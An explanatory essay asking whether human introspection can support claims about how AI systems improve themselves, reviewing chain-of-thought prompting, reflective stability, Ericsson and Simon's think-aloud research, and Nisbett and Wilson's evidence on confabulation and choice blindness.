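# Can Human Introspection Ground Claims About How Intelligent Systems Improve Themselves?

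## Introspection, self-improvement and the steps that connect them

Introspection is the way people learn about their own minds from the inside, as when they notice that they are anxious or that they have just talked themselves out of a purchase. Philosophers and psychologists have disagreed for well over a century about how far to trust it. The disagreement matters for theories of artificial intelligence because many arguments about how an intelligent machine would improve itself, or whether it would keep its goals while doing so, begin with something a person noticed in their own thinking. How much can such an observation establish about a mind that is not human?

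Suppose a researcher notices that she solves hard problems by talking herself through them one step at a time. She concludes that a machine able to improve itself must do the same.

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google asked readers to consider their own thinking during a multi-step word problem, and observed that people typically break such a problem into parts. They then tried to get language models (programs that write text by predicting what comes next) to do the same by putting eight worked examples, with the intermediate steps written out, before each new question. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this raised accuracy on GSM8K, a collection of maths word problems, from 16% to 47%. The technique has since become a standard way of prompting.

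The case for working in steps rested on experiments, though, not on the resemblance to human thought. To test whether extra computation alone explained the gain, Wei and colleagues had a model print a row of dots in place of the steps. They also had it write the steps only after giving its answer. Both versions did about as well as using no steps, so the steps themselves seemed to matter. But the gain appeared only in models of around 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly. So even in about the most favorable case for introspection, the researcher's "must" would have been wrong, because working in steps helped some systems and hurt others.

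### The terms

Introspection has no generally accepted definition, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) lists three conditions that few philosophers would drop. Introspection yields beliefs about mental states rather than the outside world, about one's own mind rather than anyone else's, and about the present or the immediate past. Someone who simply feels their anger has introspected, whereas someone who sees their scowl in the mirror and realises they are angry has learned it in a way that anyone else in the room could have. Many philosophers add further conditions, such as that the access be direct or take some effort, but they disagree about these.

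The time limit excludes much of what people casually call introspection ("I always work best under pressure"), which is memory, generalisation or forecast. A person who knows that they were thinking about Montaigne on yesterday's walk knows it by memory, and no one can introspect how they will feel if their candidate loses an election. The looser term *introspective report* therefore covers whatever a person says about their own mental states or processes, whether or not introspection produced it.

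Psychologists also separate the *product* of thinking, which is the thought, choice or answer that reaches awareness, from the *process*, which is the mental work that produced it. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, borrow an example from the psychologist George Miller. When people are asked for their mother's maiden name, the answer arrives at once. When asked how they came up with it, they can only reply that it just came to them, because they are aware of the product but not the process.

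*Privileged access* is knowledge of one's own mind that an outsider with the same public evidence could not match. For example, a patient knows better than the dentist whether a decayed tooth hurts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) splits the idea into two claims, that such knowledge is unusually secure and that people reach it by a method nobody else can use on them. The second can be true without the first. The encyclopedia's entry on introspection adapts a comparison from the philosopher Crispin Wright, in which only one person can see into a kaleidoscope. Others who want to know which colour dominates should ask that person, but the viewer may be colour-blind without knowing it, and may see eightfold symmetry where people familiar with the toy's design know that it is sixfold.

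When introspection fails, people sometimes give an explanation anyway. *Confabulation* is a sincere but false account of one's own reasons or mental processes. For example, a man who slept badly might snap at a colleague and sincerely blame the colleague's tone. The same encyclopedia entry describes an experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues, who showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, they used sleight of hand to present the rejected face as the chosen one, then asked participants to explain their choice. Participants noticed the switch only 28% of the time. One man who had picked a dark-haired woman explained that he loved blondes. The experimenters compared explanations from switched and unswitched trials for hesitation, detail and emotion, and found no systematic difference that would have revealed the error.

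The remaining two terms come from the theory of artificial agents, but both have human versions. In *recursive self-improvement*, a system improves its own ability to make further improvements. A student who memorises fifty French verbs has improved, but one who finds a better way to study, and then uses it to get better at finding ways to study, has done something closer to the recursive kind. The usual machine example is a program that rewrites its own code and so becomes better at rewriting it.

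An agent has *reflective stability* if it would keep its goals and ways of reasoning after examining them and being able to change them. LessWrong's *Reflective stability*, an entry on a forum where much of this theory developed, defines a reflectively stable agent as one that, given a free choice of how to modify itself or design a successor, makes only agents that think the same way in the respect at issue. The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2016), in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, gives the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not now want anyone killed and can foresee what he would do after taking it. A smoker who would gladly take a pill to remove the craving lacks stability in that respect, however stable the rest of their character. Someone who agrees about Gandhi by imagining being offered the pill themselves is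 predicting a choice they have not faced, so by the time limit above they are not introspecting in the strict sense.

### From one report to other minds

The researcher who talks herself through problems needs her report to be right about her own mind, and she needs what holds for human minds to hold for machines. The *accuracy question* is whether an introspective report is true of the mind that gives it. The *transfer question* is whether what is true of human minds is also true of other intelligent systems. Answering yes to one does not imply a yes to the other.

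An accurate report of how a person does a task may not describe how a computer does it. In a 1978 study cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hamilton and Sanford asked people whether pairs of letters such as M and O were in alphabetical order, and then how they had decided. Some said they had run through the letters in between. They took longer when they reported running through more letters, which is good evidence that their reports were true. But an ordinary computer stores letters as numbers and compares two of them in a single operation, no matter how far apart they are in the alphabet. An engineer who concluded from these reports that any system must run through the letters in between would have been wrong, even though the reports were accurate.

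People and programs can also share a process that people explain wrongly. In one of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, shoppers choosing between identical pairs of stockings were swayed by where each pair lay on the table, but explained their choice by its quality. A program that compares items in a list might similarly favour the last one because of a quirk in its design. A psychologist who had discovered the position effect in people would do well to look for it in the program, whereas the shoppers' own explanation would be false for both.

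*Introspection in AI* (Grosse, 2013), a short essay by a machine-learning researcher, collects the standard objections to building programs from introspection. These fall under the two questions of whether introspection is accurate and whether its lessons carry over to computers. One objection to its accuracy is that the explanations people give are probably idealised stories about a much messier process. Another objection is that computers differ too much from brains for the lessons to carry over, since a computer can run through billions of operations in sequence while a brain has better associative memory. This second objection would still apply even if a person were right about every detail of their own thinking.

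The accuracy question also contains three separate questions. When the researcher says that she talks herself through problems, she may mean only that sentences pass through her mind as she works, which is a claim about products that she is well placed to make. If she means that the sentences are how she solves the problems, she is making a claim about process. The sentences might instead be a commentary on work that goes on elsewhere, and she could not tell which by attending to them. Finally, she may mean that people in general think like this, and the history of psychology is discouraging about such claims. In the early twentieth century, laboratories that trained their observers in introspection could not agree on whether thought without mental images exists, a dispute that helped to discredit the method. The observers did much better on simple sensations, such as the smallest difference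 in brightness that a person can detect.

Kammerer and Frankish (2023), in *What forms could introspective systems take?*, suggest why people underrate the difficulty of transfer. Everyone knows that senses can differ from human ones, because bats find their way by echo and some snakes see infrared. Examples of alien introspection are much harder to find, so people can easily assume that the human kind is the only kind. Kammerer and Frankish argue that minds could differ in how directly their states feed into their representations of those states, whether the output resembles a belief or a sensation, and how far they can alter the mechanism at will. If they are right, a machine might differ from people both in how it thinks and in how it finds out what it is thinking.

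Lessons from human introspection could still apply to machines. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text written by people, including worked solutions to problems, which may be part of why a technique drawn from human problem-solving worked on them. This explanation would not apply to a program that learned another way, and it may weaken as a system rewrites itself.

### What introspection does in an argument

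How much the two questions matter depends on how an observation is used. Sometimes it only suggests a hypothesis, as in the chain-of-thought experiments. A much older example is the General Problem Solver, a program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon began in the 1950s. Grosse notes that they built it on intuitions about how people solve problems and developed it by working through many examples by hand. An inaccurate report can be good enough for this purpose, because if the program solves the problems, the idea was a good one even if the person who had it was wrong about how their own mind works. The program's success therefore does not show that the report was accurate. Wei and colleagues also left open what computations in a model support its answers.

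An observation may instead serve as *evidence for a general claim about minds*. Both "I reason in words, so reasoning requires words" and the imaginary researcher's argument use introspection this way. This is by far the most demanding use, because the report must be accurate, it must hold for people generally, and the feature it describes must belong to intelligence in general, not just to humans. Even then, a claim that something is required needs evidence beyond introspection, since people can't learn about other ways of doing something by introspecting on how they do it themselves.

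Other arguments take the limits of introspection as a premise. They hold that humans cannot inspect their own machinery but a machine could, so a machine could improve itself in ways that we cannot. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) lists better support for introspection among the likely advantages of artificial minds, because people can think about their thoughts but not about their individual neurons. Evidence that people misreport their own mental processes weakens the general claims in the last paragraph, but it supports the claim here that humans see little of their own workings. It does not show how much a machine would see of its own workings, or how much it would understand of what it saw. A person given a complete wiring diagram of their own brain would not automatically know how to think better.

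It is also unclear whether a program that reads its own code is introspecting. Its programmers can open the same file, so by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's conditions for introspection, the program looks more like a patient studying their own brain scan. Kammerer and Frankish define introspection more broadly, as any process by which a system represents its own current mental states in a form it can use to control its behaviour immediately. A program that read its own current state and acted on it immediately might well qualify. Under either definition, if the machine's advantage lies in having readable code, human introspection is a poor guide to the size of that advantage, however accurate it is about human minds.

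### Three views of introspective reports

The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon hold that verbal reports are usable data when collected under the right conditions. Nisbett and Wilson hold that people's reports on their own mental processes are mostly inferences, drawn from the same common-sense theories an onlooker would use. Grosse holds that introspection can suggest ideas but that only mathematics and experiment can settle whether they are right.

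Von Eckhardt (2017), in *Introspection, psychology of*, sets the positions of Ericsson and Simon and of Nisbett and Wilson side by side. The two camps disagree about accuracy, but less than their slogans suggest, because much of the evidence for accuracy concerns what people say is passing through their minds during a task, while much of the evidence against it concerns what people say caused their choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on self-knowledge quotes Wilson as later conceding, in 2002, that people do have privileged access to the causes of their responses when the conscious self caused them. Grosse's view instead concerns what introspective reports are fit for. One can accept everything Ericsson and Simon claim about people and still side with Grosse about machines, because the accuracy of human reports doesn't settle whether what they show transfers to machines.

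A sceptic can still use the reports. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Introspection* describes what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called heterophenomenology, in which the investigator records what people say about their minds and treats it as something to explain, without taking it at face value. The philosopher Maja Spener doubts that introspection has any one level of reliability. In a 2024 book that the entry on self-knowledge discusses, she separates deliberate attention to an experience, passive awareness of it, and later recollection, and argues that the reliability of each depends on how an inquiry uses it. On her approach, the researcher's report of what is going through her head halfway through a problem and her claim a week later that talking in steps is why she is good at mathematics are two pieces of evidence that need separate checks.

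## The case for treating verbal reports as data

Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* for trusting what a researcher says while working on a problem more than her explanation a week later. During the work, she can simply say what she is attending to, but afterward she has to reconstruct it and may fill the gaps with general ideas about how people solve such problems.

Ericsson and Simon objected to a double standard. Behaviourism, the school that wanted psychology to study only observable behaviour, had pushed introspection aside. Experimenters still accepted a subject's "yes" or "no" as hard data, but they dismissed the same subject's remark that he was looking for a small yellow circle. Ericsson and Simon saw no principled difference between the two. Both are behaviour, and an experimenter who records either needs a theory of how people produce it, much as a physicist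 who weighs things needs a theory of the balance.

Some verbal reports are stronger evidence than others. Suppose an experimenter asks someone who has just solved a puzzle whether they used subgoals. A "yes" is weak evidence, because people could easily say it without consulting any memory of what they did. If the solver instead names a particular subgoal without prompting, and it fits both the puzzle and the moves they made, the report is hard to explain unless they had that subgoal in mind at the time. Ericsson and Simon called reports of this second kind "a valuable and thoroughly reliable source of information about cognitive processes".

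### What a person can report

In their model, short-term memory holds the few items a person is attending to, perhaps four at once. Long-term memory holds vastly more but takes roughly eight to ten seconds to store each new item. A speaker can directly voice only what is in short-term memory at that moment. Once an item has left short-term memory, the speaker can report it only if some trace reached long-term memory and the speaker can retrieve it.

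Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head will probably attend to 45 and 7, a carried 3, the intermediate product 315, and finally 765. They could say any of these aloud as they went. Someone adding 3 and 4 has no intermediate steps to report, because the 7 comes straight from memory, as a mother's maiden name does. The features people use to recognise a face also never enter short-term memory.

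Practice turns tasks whose steps people can report into tasks whose steps they can't. Ericsson and Simon compare this to compiling a computer program, which makes it run perhaps ten times faster but hides its intermediate results. A beginner can therefore often report steps that an expert can't.

What the experimenter asks for matters as much as what the person has in mind. Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of verbalization:

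- **Level 1** is saying aloud thoughts that are already in words, such as the digits in a multiplication. It should leave the thinking unchanged.
- **Level 2** is putting into words something that was not verbal, such as the position of a puzzle piece. It may slow people down, but they should still solve the problem in the same way.
- **Level 3** adds work that the task did not require. Drivers who must report every hazard have to keep checking what they see against the instruction, and people who must give a reason for each move may have to invent one. This can change the thinking itself.

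Two of the experiments they reviewed show the difference between thinking aloud and giving reasons. In 1973 Karpf gave 40 people a series of discrimination problems to solve while thinking aloud, and had 20 others solve them in silence. The talkers took about 50% longer but solved as many. In 1962 Gagné and Smith had some people state a reason for every move in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving discs between pegs. Those people found shorter solutions than the others, and later did better on a harder version. Asking for reasons would therefore have misled an experimenter who wanted to know how people normally solve the puzzle.

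A *concurrent* report is given during the task and a *retrospective* one afterwards. Ericsson and Simon accept retrospective reports when the task is short and the person is asked immediately afterwards what they remember of that particular attempt. They distrust questions such as "How did you do these tasks?" after a long series of trials, because these encourage people to theorise.

### From protocols to the General Problem Solver

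Simon had been working from such records for more than two decades by then. In the mid-1950s he, Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in symbolic logic. It used heuristics, so it typically explored only about fifty branches on its harder proofs, where blind search would have faced an astronomical number. But a program that finds a proof may not find it the way people do. Simon and Newell therefore collected detailed records of people working on the same problems, looked for differences between the people and the program, and changed the program to bring it closer. They describe this method in *Human Problem Solving*, a survey of their theory as it stood in 1970.

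Think-aloud protocols were central to this work. In these protocols, people proving theorems would pass over an expression as too complicated, or remark that a particular rule looked as if it would apply. They often compared what they had with what they wanted and chose a step that would reduce the difference. Newell and Simon built this method, *means-ends analysis*, into the General Problem Solver.

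A small Tower of Hanoi shows how an analyst gets from words to a rule. Three discs sit on the left peg, with the largest at the bottom. The solver must move them all to the right peg, one at a time, without ever putting a disc on a smaller one. Here is an invented protocol from before the first move:

| What the solver says | What the analyst records |
|---|---|
| "The big one has to end up on the right." | Goal: large disc to the right peg |
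| "But there are two on top of it." | Obstacle: the large disc cannot move yet |
| "So those go in the middle." | New goal: medium and small discs to the middle peg |
| "The small one's in the way of that, so it goes right for now." | New goal, then a move: small disc to the right peg |

The analyst might write a general rule from this, in which the solver finds the largest disc that is out of place and moves it where it belongs. If other discs block it, the solver sets a goal of moving the largest of them to the spare peg and applies the same rule to that goal.

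The solver never stated the rule in general terms. It is the analyst's theory, and its predictions could be wrong. For example, it predicts that once the large disc has reached the right peg, the solver will move the small one back to the left. A solver who made a different move at that point would be following some other rule.

The moves alone could not have established this rule, because another solver could make the same seven moves without setting any goals. That solver might know to move the small disc on every other turn, always in the same direction around the pegs, and to make the only other legal move in between. Only what they said would distinguish the two solvers, which is the best reason for recording it.

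Reading a protocol still takes judgment, and an analyst who expects to find subgoals may find them in ambiguous remarks. Waterman and Newell (1971), in *Protocol Analysis as a Task for Artificial Intelligence*, tried to automate this analysis with a program that turned a solver's words into a running description of what the solver knew. Analysts can also look for evidence outside the words. In one of Newell and Simon's puzzles, people replace the letters in DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT with digits so that the sum works, given that D is 5. There are 362,880 ways to assign the other nine digits, yet many people finish within ten minutes. They also fill in the letters in roughly the same order, as one would expect if they always turned next to the column with the fewest unknowns, whatever they say they are doing.

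Means-ends analysis was central to the theory for about a decade, until records from a wider range of tasks led Simon and Newell to treat it as a special case of more general ways of using information to guide a search.

### Tests of the method

Thinking aloud can be unreliable evidence of how people think, either because talking changes the thinking, which psychologists call *reactivity*, or because the words misdescribe it. Most experiments test for reactivity, because doing so requires only a comparison with people who work in silence.

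In *The validity of verbal protocols*, Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989) used four tasks to test the limits of Ericsson and Simon's model. They had 24 students add three three-digit numbers, unscramble five-letter words, choose the better of two gambles, and complete Raven's matrices, which are visual patterns with a piece missing. Each student did all four tasks, with a different reporting condition for each task and 45 scored problems per task. The model implied that talking should not affect accuracy on the word puzzles or the gambles. It might interfere with addition, which puts a heavy load on short-term memory, and with the matrices, which people have to translate from pictures into words.

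| Task | Risk to accuracy, on the model | Accuracy when thinking aloud | Typical time, silent → aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Yes | Down 14 points | 14.8 → 15.9 seconds |
| Word puzzles | No | No reliable change | 14.2 → 20.4 seconds |
| Gambles | No | Up 20 points | 33.8 → 41.2 seconds |
| Raven's matrices | Yes | No reliable change | 35.8 → 38.4 seconds |

The model's predictions held for addition and the word puzzles, but performance on the gambles changed when it should not have, and the matrices showed none of the disruption the model allowed for. Russo and colleagues speculate that students with an experimenter listening may have done the tedious multiplication that the gambles called for instead of taking shortcuts. Each accuracy figure comes from only six students, so the exact sizes of the effects deserve little weight. Their advice to include a silent group for comparison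 is sound regardless, because researchers can't yet use the theory to predict which tasks will be unaffected by thinking aloud.

A much larger body of evidence favours Ericsson and Simon. In *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (2011), Fox, Ericsson and Best pooled 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who reported their thoughts during a task with people who did the task in silence. The correlation between thinking aloud and performance was −0.03, indistinguishable from zero. People who were asked to describe or explain their thoughts performed better, as Ericsson and Simon's model implies. Every kind of reporting tended to slow people down.

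An average near zero rules out a large general effect, but it could combine gains on some tasks with losses on others. It may also hide differences between people. For example, Fox and Charness (2010) found in *How to Gain Eleven IQ Points in Ten Minutes* that older adults did better on Raven's matrices when they thought aloud.

Even when talking changes nothing, the words may be mere commentary. To rule this out, researchers have to compare the words with something else the person does. An often-cited experiment by Verplanck and Oskamp seemed to show a mismatch between what people said and what they did. People sorted cards into two piles while stating the rule they were following. When the experimenters rewarded correct sorting, people put about 72% of the cards in the right pile but stated a correct rule only 48% of the time.

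Dulany and O'Connell found a simpler explanation. With two piles, half of all guesses are right, so someone who knows the answer for 44% of the cards and guesses the rest will get 72% right. That 44% is close to the 48% of trials on which people stated a correct rule. When Dulany and O'Connell repeated the experiment, people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. This consistency is impressive, but a short verbal rule was enough to decide where each card went.

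Reports given afterwards are less reliable. Russo and colleagues also had students solve problems in silence and describe their thinking as soon as they finished. With only their own answers in front of them, students made an average of 4.6 statements per matrix problem, against 17.7 when thinking aloud. When students saw the original addition problem again, they made more statements than students who had thought aloud, 13.3 against 10.1. Some were probably redoing the sum and reporting the new calculation as the old one, though Russo and colleagues could not prove this because they had no independent record of the original thinking. Most of these problems took less than a minute. If immediate reports on such short tasks can omit or add so much, an account of last week's thinking needs a good deal of independent evidence.

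### How much of self-improvement people can report

Ericsson and Simon hold that people can report only some of what their minds do. They exclude recognition, direct recall and highly practised skill, and they quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's warning that a protocol is reliable for what it contains but not for what it leaves out. The model fits best where people work through a problem deliberately, in steps they attend to.

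Ericsson and Simon concede less about learning and insight than one might expect. Many experiments had seemed to show people learning a rule without being aware of it. Ericsson and Simon reply that the experimenters had often asked too late or too vaguely, and that people could usually report a rule, or something close to it, when asked a clear question right after the last trial. On sudden insight, they cite a 1937 study by Durkin in which people solved block puzzles while thinking aloud. Some reported flashes of insight, but their protocols always contained the steps leading up to them.

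Durkin's solvers, however, already had a puzzle in front of them. Simon and Newell admit they have only "fragmentary and conjectural" answers about how people come to see a new problem in a useful way. Their example is a knockout tennis tournament with 109 players, whose organisers want as few matches as possible. Every match eliminates one player, so any arrangement takes exactly 108 matches, but someone who doesn't notice this faces a hopeless search through the possible pairings. A protocol might record the moment when someone says "each match knocks one person out" without revealing what made them think of it.

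The student from the previous section, who finds a better way to learn French verbs, shows how much verbal reports can reveal about self-improvement. One evening she notices that she has forgotten yesterday's list, decides to test herself instead of rereading, and compares her scores. If she thought aloud as she did this, her words would be good evidence of how she went about it, and might even yield a means-ends rule. They would be much poorer evidence of why she thought of testing herself, and would reveal almost nothing about the changes in memory that made it work. After a few months, the method might be so habitual that she no longer noticed using it.

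She also couldn't report that self-testing was *why* she improved. Ericsson and Simon make a similar point in reply to Nisbett and Wilson's objection that people mostly infer their mental processes. Someone in one group of an experiment can't remember why they behaved differently from another group, because their thinking never included the comparison. The student likewise has no memory of what would have happened if she had kept rereading. To find out whether self-testing helped, she would need to compare the two methods, for example by learning some lists with each.

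That is a serious limit for arguments about recursive self-improvement, which depend more on how much each change helps with finding the next than on how someone makes a change. People who write down their own rules for discovery, as the computer scientist Douglas Lenat did for his programs AM and Eurisko, are also giving the kind of general, after-the-fact account that Ericsson and Simon trust least.

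Even an accurate verbal protocol leaves open whether a machine should use the same method, because the method may be a workaround for a human limitation. When chess players consider a move, they typically follow one line of play until they can judge it, then return to the current position and start on another. Simon and Newell attribute this to short-term memory, which is too small to hold many half-explored lines. A computer can store them all and keep switching to the most promising one. Simon and a colleague used that strategy in a program for finding checkmates, and it appeared to be considerably more efficient than the human method.

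## The case that people infer their mental processes instead of observing them

Outside a laboratory, people rarely ask someone to think aloud. They more often ask why someone took a job or how they came up with an idea, and most of us answer easily. In 1977, three years before Ericsson and Simon's paper, Nisbett and Wilson argued that these answers seldom come from introspection. They proposed that a woman explaining why she took a job judges what would plausibly lead someone to take it, as an onlooker would.

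Other psychologists had already claimed that people are aware only of the products of their thinking. Nisbett and Wilson pointed out that the evidence for this came from research on perception and memory, where nobody expects much insight. For example, nobody expects people to know how much they relied on converging lines to judge a distance. But people talk fluently about why they like a colleague, so a sceptic has to show that such answers are often wrong and explain where they come from.

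### Reports as judgements of plausibility

Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain their own responses using theories about what causes what. Some are explicit rules ("I stopped because the light was changing"). Others come from experience, as when a golfer believes that a bad round always makes him grouchy. When people have no theory that applies, they look for a cause that seems to go with the effect. On this account, someone explaining why she enjoyed a party would ask herself why people enjoy parties, answer "the people there", and use her private knowledge only to check that the people she most dislikes were absent.

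People's theories about why they act or feel as they do are often right. If a stranger punches a man and walks off, the man will say that he dislikes the stranger because of the punch, and no one would doubt him. Nisbett and Wilson expect people to be accurate whenever the real cause is noticeable and plausible and has few plausible rivals. But they attribute this accuracy to a theory that happens to fit the case. A correct report therefore shows that someone introspected only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who knows only the general situation.

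Nisbett and Wilson also accepted that people know what they are attending to, feeling and intending, usually better than anyone else does. But they argued that people lack direct knowledge of how one such state led to another.

### The evidence from 1977

"Telling More Than We Can Know" takes its best example of problem-solving from an experiment Norman Maier published in 1931. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone holding one to reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. Each time they found a way, he asked for another. Most people failed to find the solution of tying a weight to one cord, setting it swinging, and catching it while holding the other. Once someone had been stuck for several minutes, Maier walked past and casually set a cord swinging. The person then typically built the pendulum within 45 seconds.

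When Maier asked how the idea had come to them, people said it had just dawned on them, or it was the only thing left to try. A psychology professor described picturing monkeys swinging from trees. Under persistent questioning, just under a third mentioned the moving cord.

Even the third who credited the moving cord may have been guessing. Before giving some people the real hint, Maier twirled a weight on a cord, which he had found did not help people solve the problem. All of them said the twirling weight had helped and denied that the moving cord had played any part. A weight on a cord looks more like the solution than a moving cord does, so a person relying on plausibility would choose it. This is strong evidence that people can credit the wrong cause within minutes of the event, but it comes from a single spatial puzzle, and spatial thinking may be unusually hard to put into words.

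Nisbett and Wilson also ran their own experiments. In the stocking study mentioned earlier, 52 participants chose the right-most of four identical pairs almost four times as often as the left-most. The experimenters found this effect by accident while trying to influence people with the smell of the stockings. No one mentioned position as a reason for their choice, and when the interviewer suggested it, nearly everyone denied it, often with a worried look. Nisbett and Wilson admit that some may have denied it to avoid seeming foolish.

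People also reported being influenced by things that had no effect on them. In another study, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some read a version without a passage about the baby's filthy crib. Removing the passage made no detectable difference to how moving students found the scene, but 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted that it would have increased the impact for them too.

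Sometimes people did not notice that their opinions had changed. In a 1973 experiment by Goethals and Reckman, high-school students discussed whether to bus children to other schools for racial integration. Each group of students shared an opinion, except for one member whom the experimenters had primed with arguments for the other side. After the discussion, most students who had favoured busing opposed it. The experimenters then asked the students what they had thought a week or two earlier, and warned that they would check the answers against the questionnaire the students had filled in at the time. On average, those who had originally favoured busing remembered having opposed it.

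The most direct test of the theory compared participants with observers. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows had women students read a long application for a job as a counsellor in a crisis centre, and varied five details, such as whether the application said that the applicant was attractive or that she had spilled coffee over her interviewer's desk. The students rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each detail had influenced each rating. Observers, who never saw the application, answered general questions, such as how much a person's looks would affect how much they liked that person. Nisbett and Bellows measured each detail's actual influence by comparing the ratings of students who had read it with those of students who had not.

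The table gives correlations, where 1 means that two sets of figures rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated.

| Rating | Students' reports and observers' guesses | Students' reports and real influence |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Students knew what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but so did the observers, whose guesses correlated with the real influences at 0.98. Both groups could have relied on the common belief that good grades suggest intelligence. Another of the five details was whether the students expected to meet the person, and few people know that they tend to think better of someone they expect to meet. Where common beliefs about these influences were wrong, students and observers made much the same mistakes.

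This evidence does not show how often people are wrong about their mental processes in ordinary life. Nisbett and Wilson say they looked for situations in which they expected participants to be mistaken. They add that their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports.

### Reasons for choices nobody made

Most of these experiments compared groups, so they could not show that any particular shopper or student had given a false reason. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, were able to show this for individuals by using the swapped photographs described earlier. In swap trials, a copy of the other face was hidden behind each picture. After the participant chose, the experimenter slid the hidden card across the table while his sleeve covered the picture the participant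 had picked.

Each of the 120 participants saw fifteen pairs of faces, three of them with a swap. They noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. The figure rose to no more than 26% after including everyone who later claimed to have noticed. People did somewhat better when they could look for as long as they liked, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference. Johansson and colleagues call the effect *choice blindness*.

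Some explanations fit only the face in the participant's hand, so they were plainly false as accounts of the choice. Others fit only the face the participant had really picked. One person said she had chosen a face because it was smiling, while holding a picture of a solemn one, so part of her original reason had evidently remained after the swap. Many other remarks, such as praise for a nose, were too general to assign to either face.

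The similarity between true and false explanations is harder to interpret. *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) compared 228 explanations of real choices with 163 explanations of swapped ones. They came from a new group of 80 people, who detected 27.5% of the swaps. Word counts and latent semantic analysis, a statistical method that measures how close texts are in meaning, showed very few differences between the two sets. People holding the wrong picture spoke of its shapely mouth or its "generous nose" much as others spoke of faces they had preferred.

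The similarity between explanations of real choices and of choices people never made shows that fluency, detail and confidence are poor signs of a true report. It doesn't show that people also make up their reasons for real choices, because a false explanation can resemble a true one. Asking quickly is not enough to get a reliable answer either, since these participants explained themselves within seconds. Ericsson and Simon would have preferred to hear what participants were thinking while they compared the faces.

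Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Digest that interviews after the experiment had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the swaps but were too polite to say so. People may also not much care which of two strangers' faces they prefer, so Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the marketplace*, repeated the trick in a supermarket in Lund, Sweden, where 180 shoppers compared two jams and two teas. The jars had a lid at each end and a divider in the middle, so that an experimenter could turn them over unseen. After shoppers named their favourite, the experimenter gave them the other one as if it were their choice, and they tried it and explained what they liked about it.

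The shoppers detected about a third of the swaps, even though the experimenters counted it as a detection if someone only remarked that the sample seemed sweeter or stronger the second time. Even when the swap was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam, they missed at least half. Hall and colleagues had promised half the shoppers a full jar or packet of whatever they chose, expecting this to make them more careful. The promise made no difference with jam, but with tea, shoppers expecting a gift caught only 20% of the swaps, against 46% for the rest.

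But choice blindness has limits. *Haptic choice blindness* (2013) reports that people choosing between objects by touch detected about 22% of swaps between similar objects but 70% between distinctive ones. People can also make the opposite mistake. In *The right face at the wrong place* (2024), Vogel, Hall and colleagues found that participants confidently rejected a face they had wanted when they reached it through the wrong action. They seem to have judged the outcome partly by whether they had moved as they intended. Johansson and Hall's group has also used swaps to study moral attitudes, where one would expect people to know their own minds better.

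### What would count as observing a process

In a 1978 reply to Nisbett and Wilson, Smith and Miller objected that no evidence could refute the theory as stated, that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the processes people supposedly cannot report, and that several of the studies used the wrong statistical tests. They also reanalysed the job-applicant experiment and found clear evidence that students had access to their own mental processes. They thought psychologists should study when people have such access instead of asking whether they have it.

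The original analysis relied on averages, which can hide what individuals know. Suppose the spilled coffee made half the students like the applicant more and the other half less. Each student might report her own reaction correctly. But the average effect would be zero, so an observer who guessed that the coffee made no difference would seem to know as much as the students.

A reader of Yvain's *The limits of introspection*, a LessWrong post about this research, raised a related worry that the few participants who noticed what was influencing them might account for the whole difference between the groups. In one of the experiments, by Nisbett and Stanley Schachter, people took electric shocks of increasing strength. Some had first swallowed a dummy pill that supposedly caused palpitations and trembling. They tolerated four times as much current as the other group, presumably because they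 blamed the pill for their symptoms, but only three of the twelve said they had thought this. If the other nine had behaved like the other group, those three would have needed to take about thirteen times the usual current to produce the difference. That seems unlikely, so the result probably still counts against introspection. The worry is still reasonable for any experiment that reports only group results.

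The missing definition is a more serious problem. Nisbett and Wilson accept that the professor in Maier's experiment did picture monkeys, and that the image may have helped him. They deny that it was the process by which he solved the problem, because they consider it only an intermediate result. They say the same of an acquaintance who recalled his mother's maiden name by first thinking of his uncle's surname. But if every step counts as a result once someone reports it, no report could ever count as access to a process. Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 and says "315" along the way has also reported an intermediate result, and a programmer could learn most of the method from enough such results.

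As Johansson and colleagues recount, the psychologist Peter White concluded in the 1980s that no one had found a valid way to separate mental processes from their products, and that more experiments of the same kind would probably be pointless. Research on the question then largely stopped. For judgements about what one perceives, Reyes and Sackur have since offered a working definition of the process as the mental operations that come before the decision. Under that definition, experiments can test whether people can report any of those operations.

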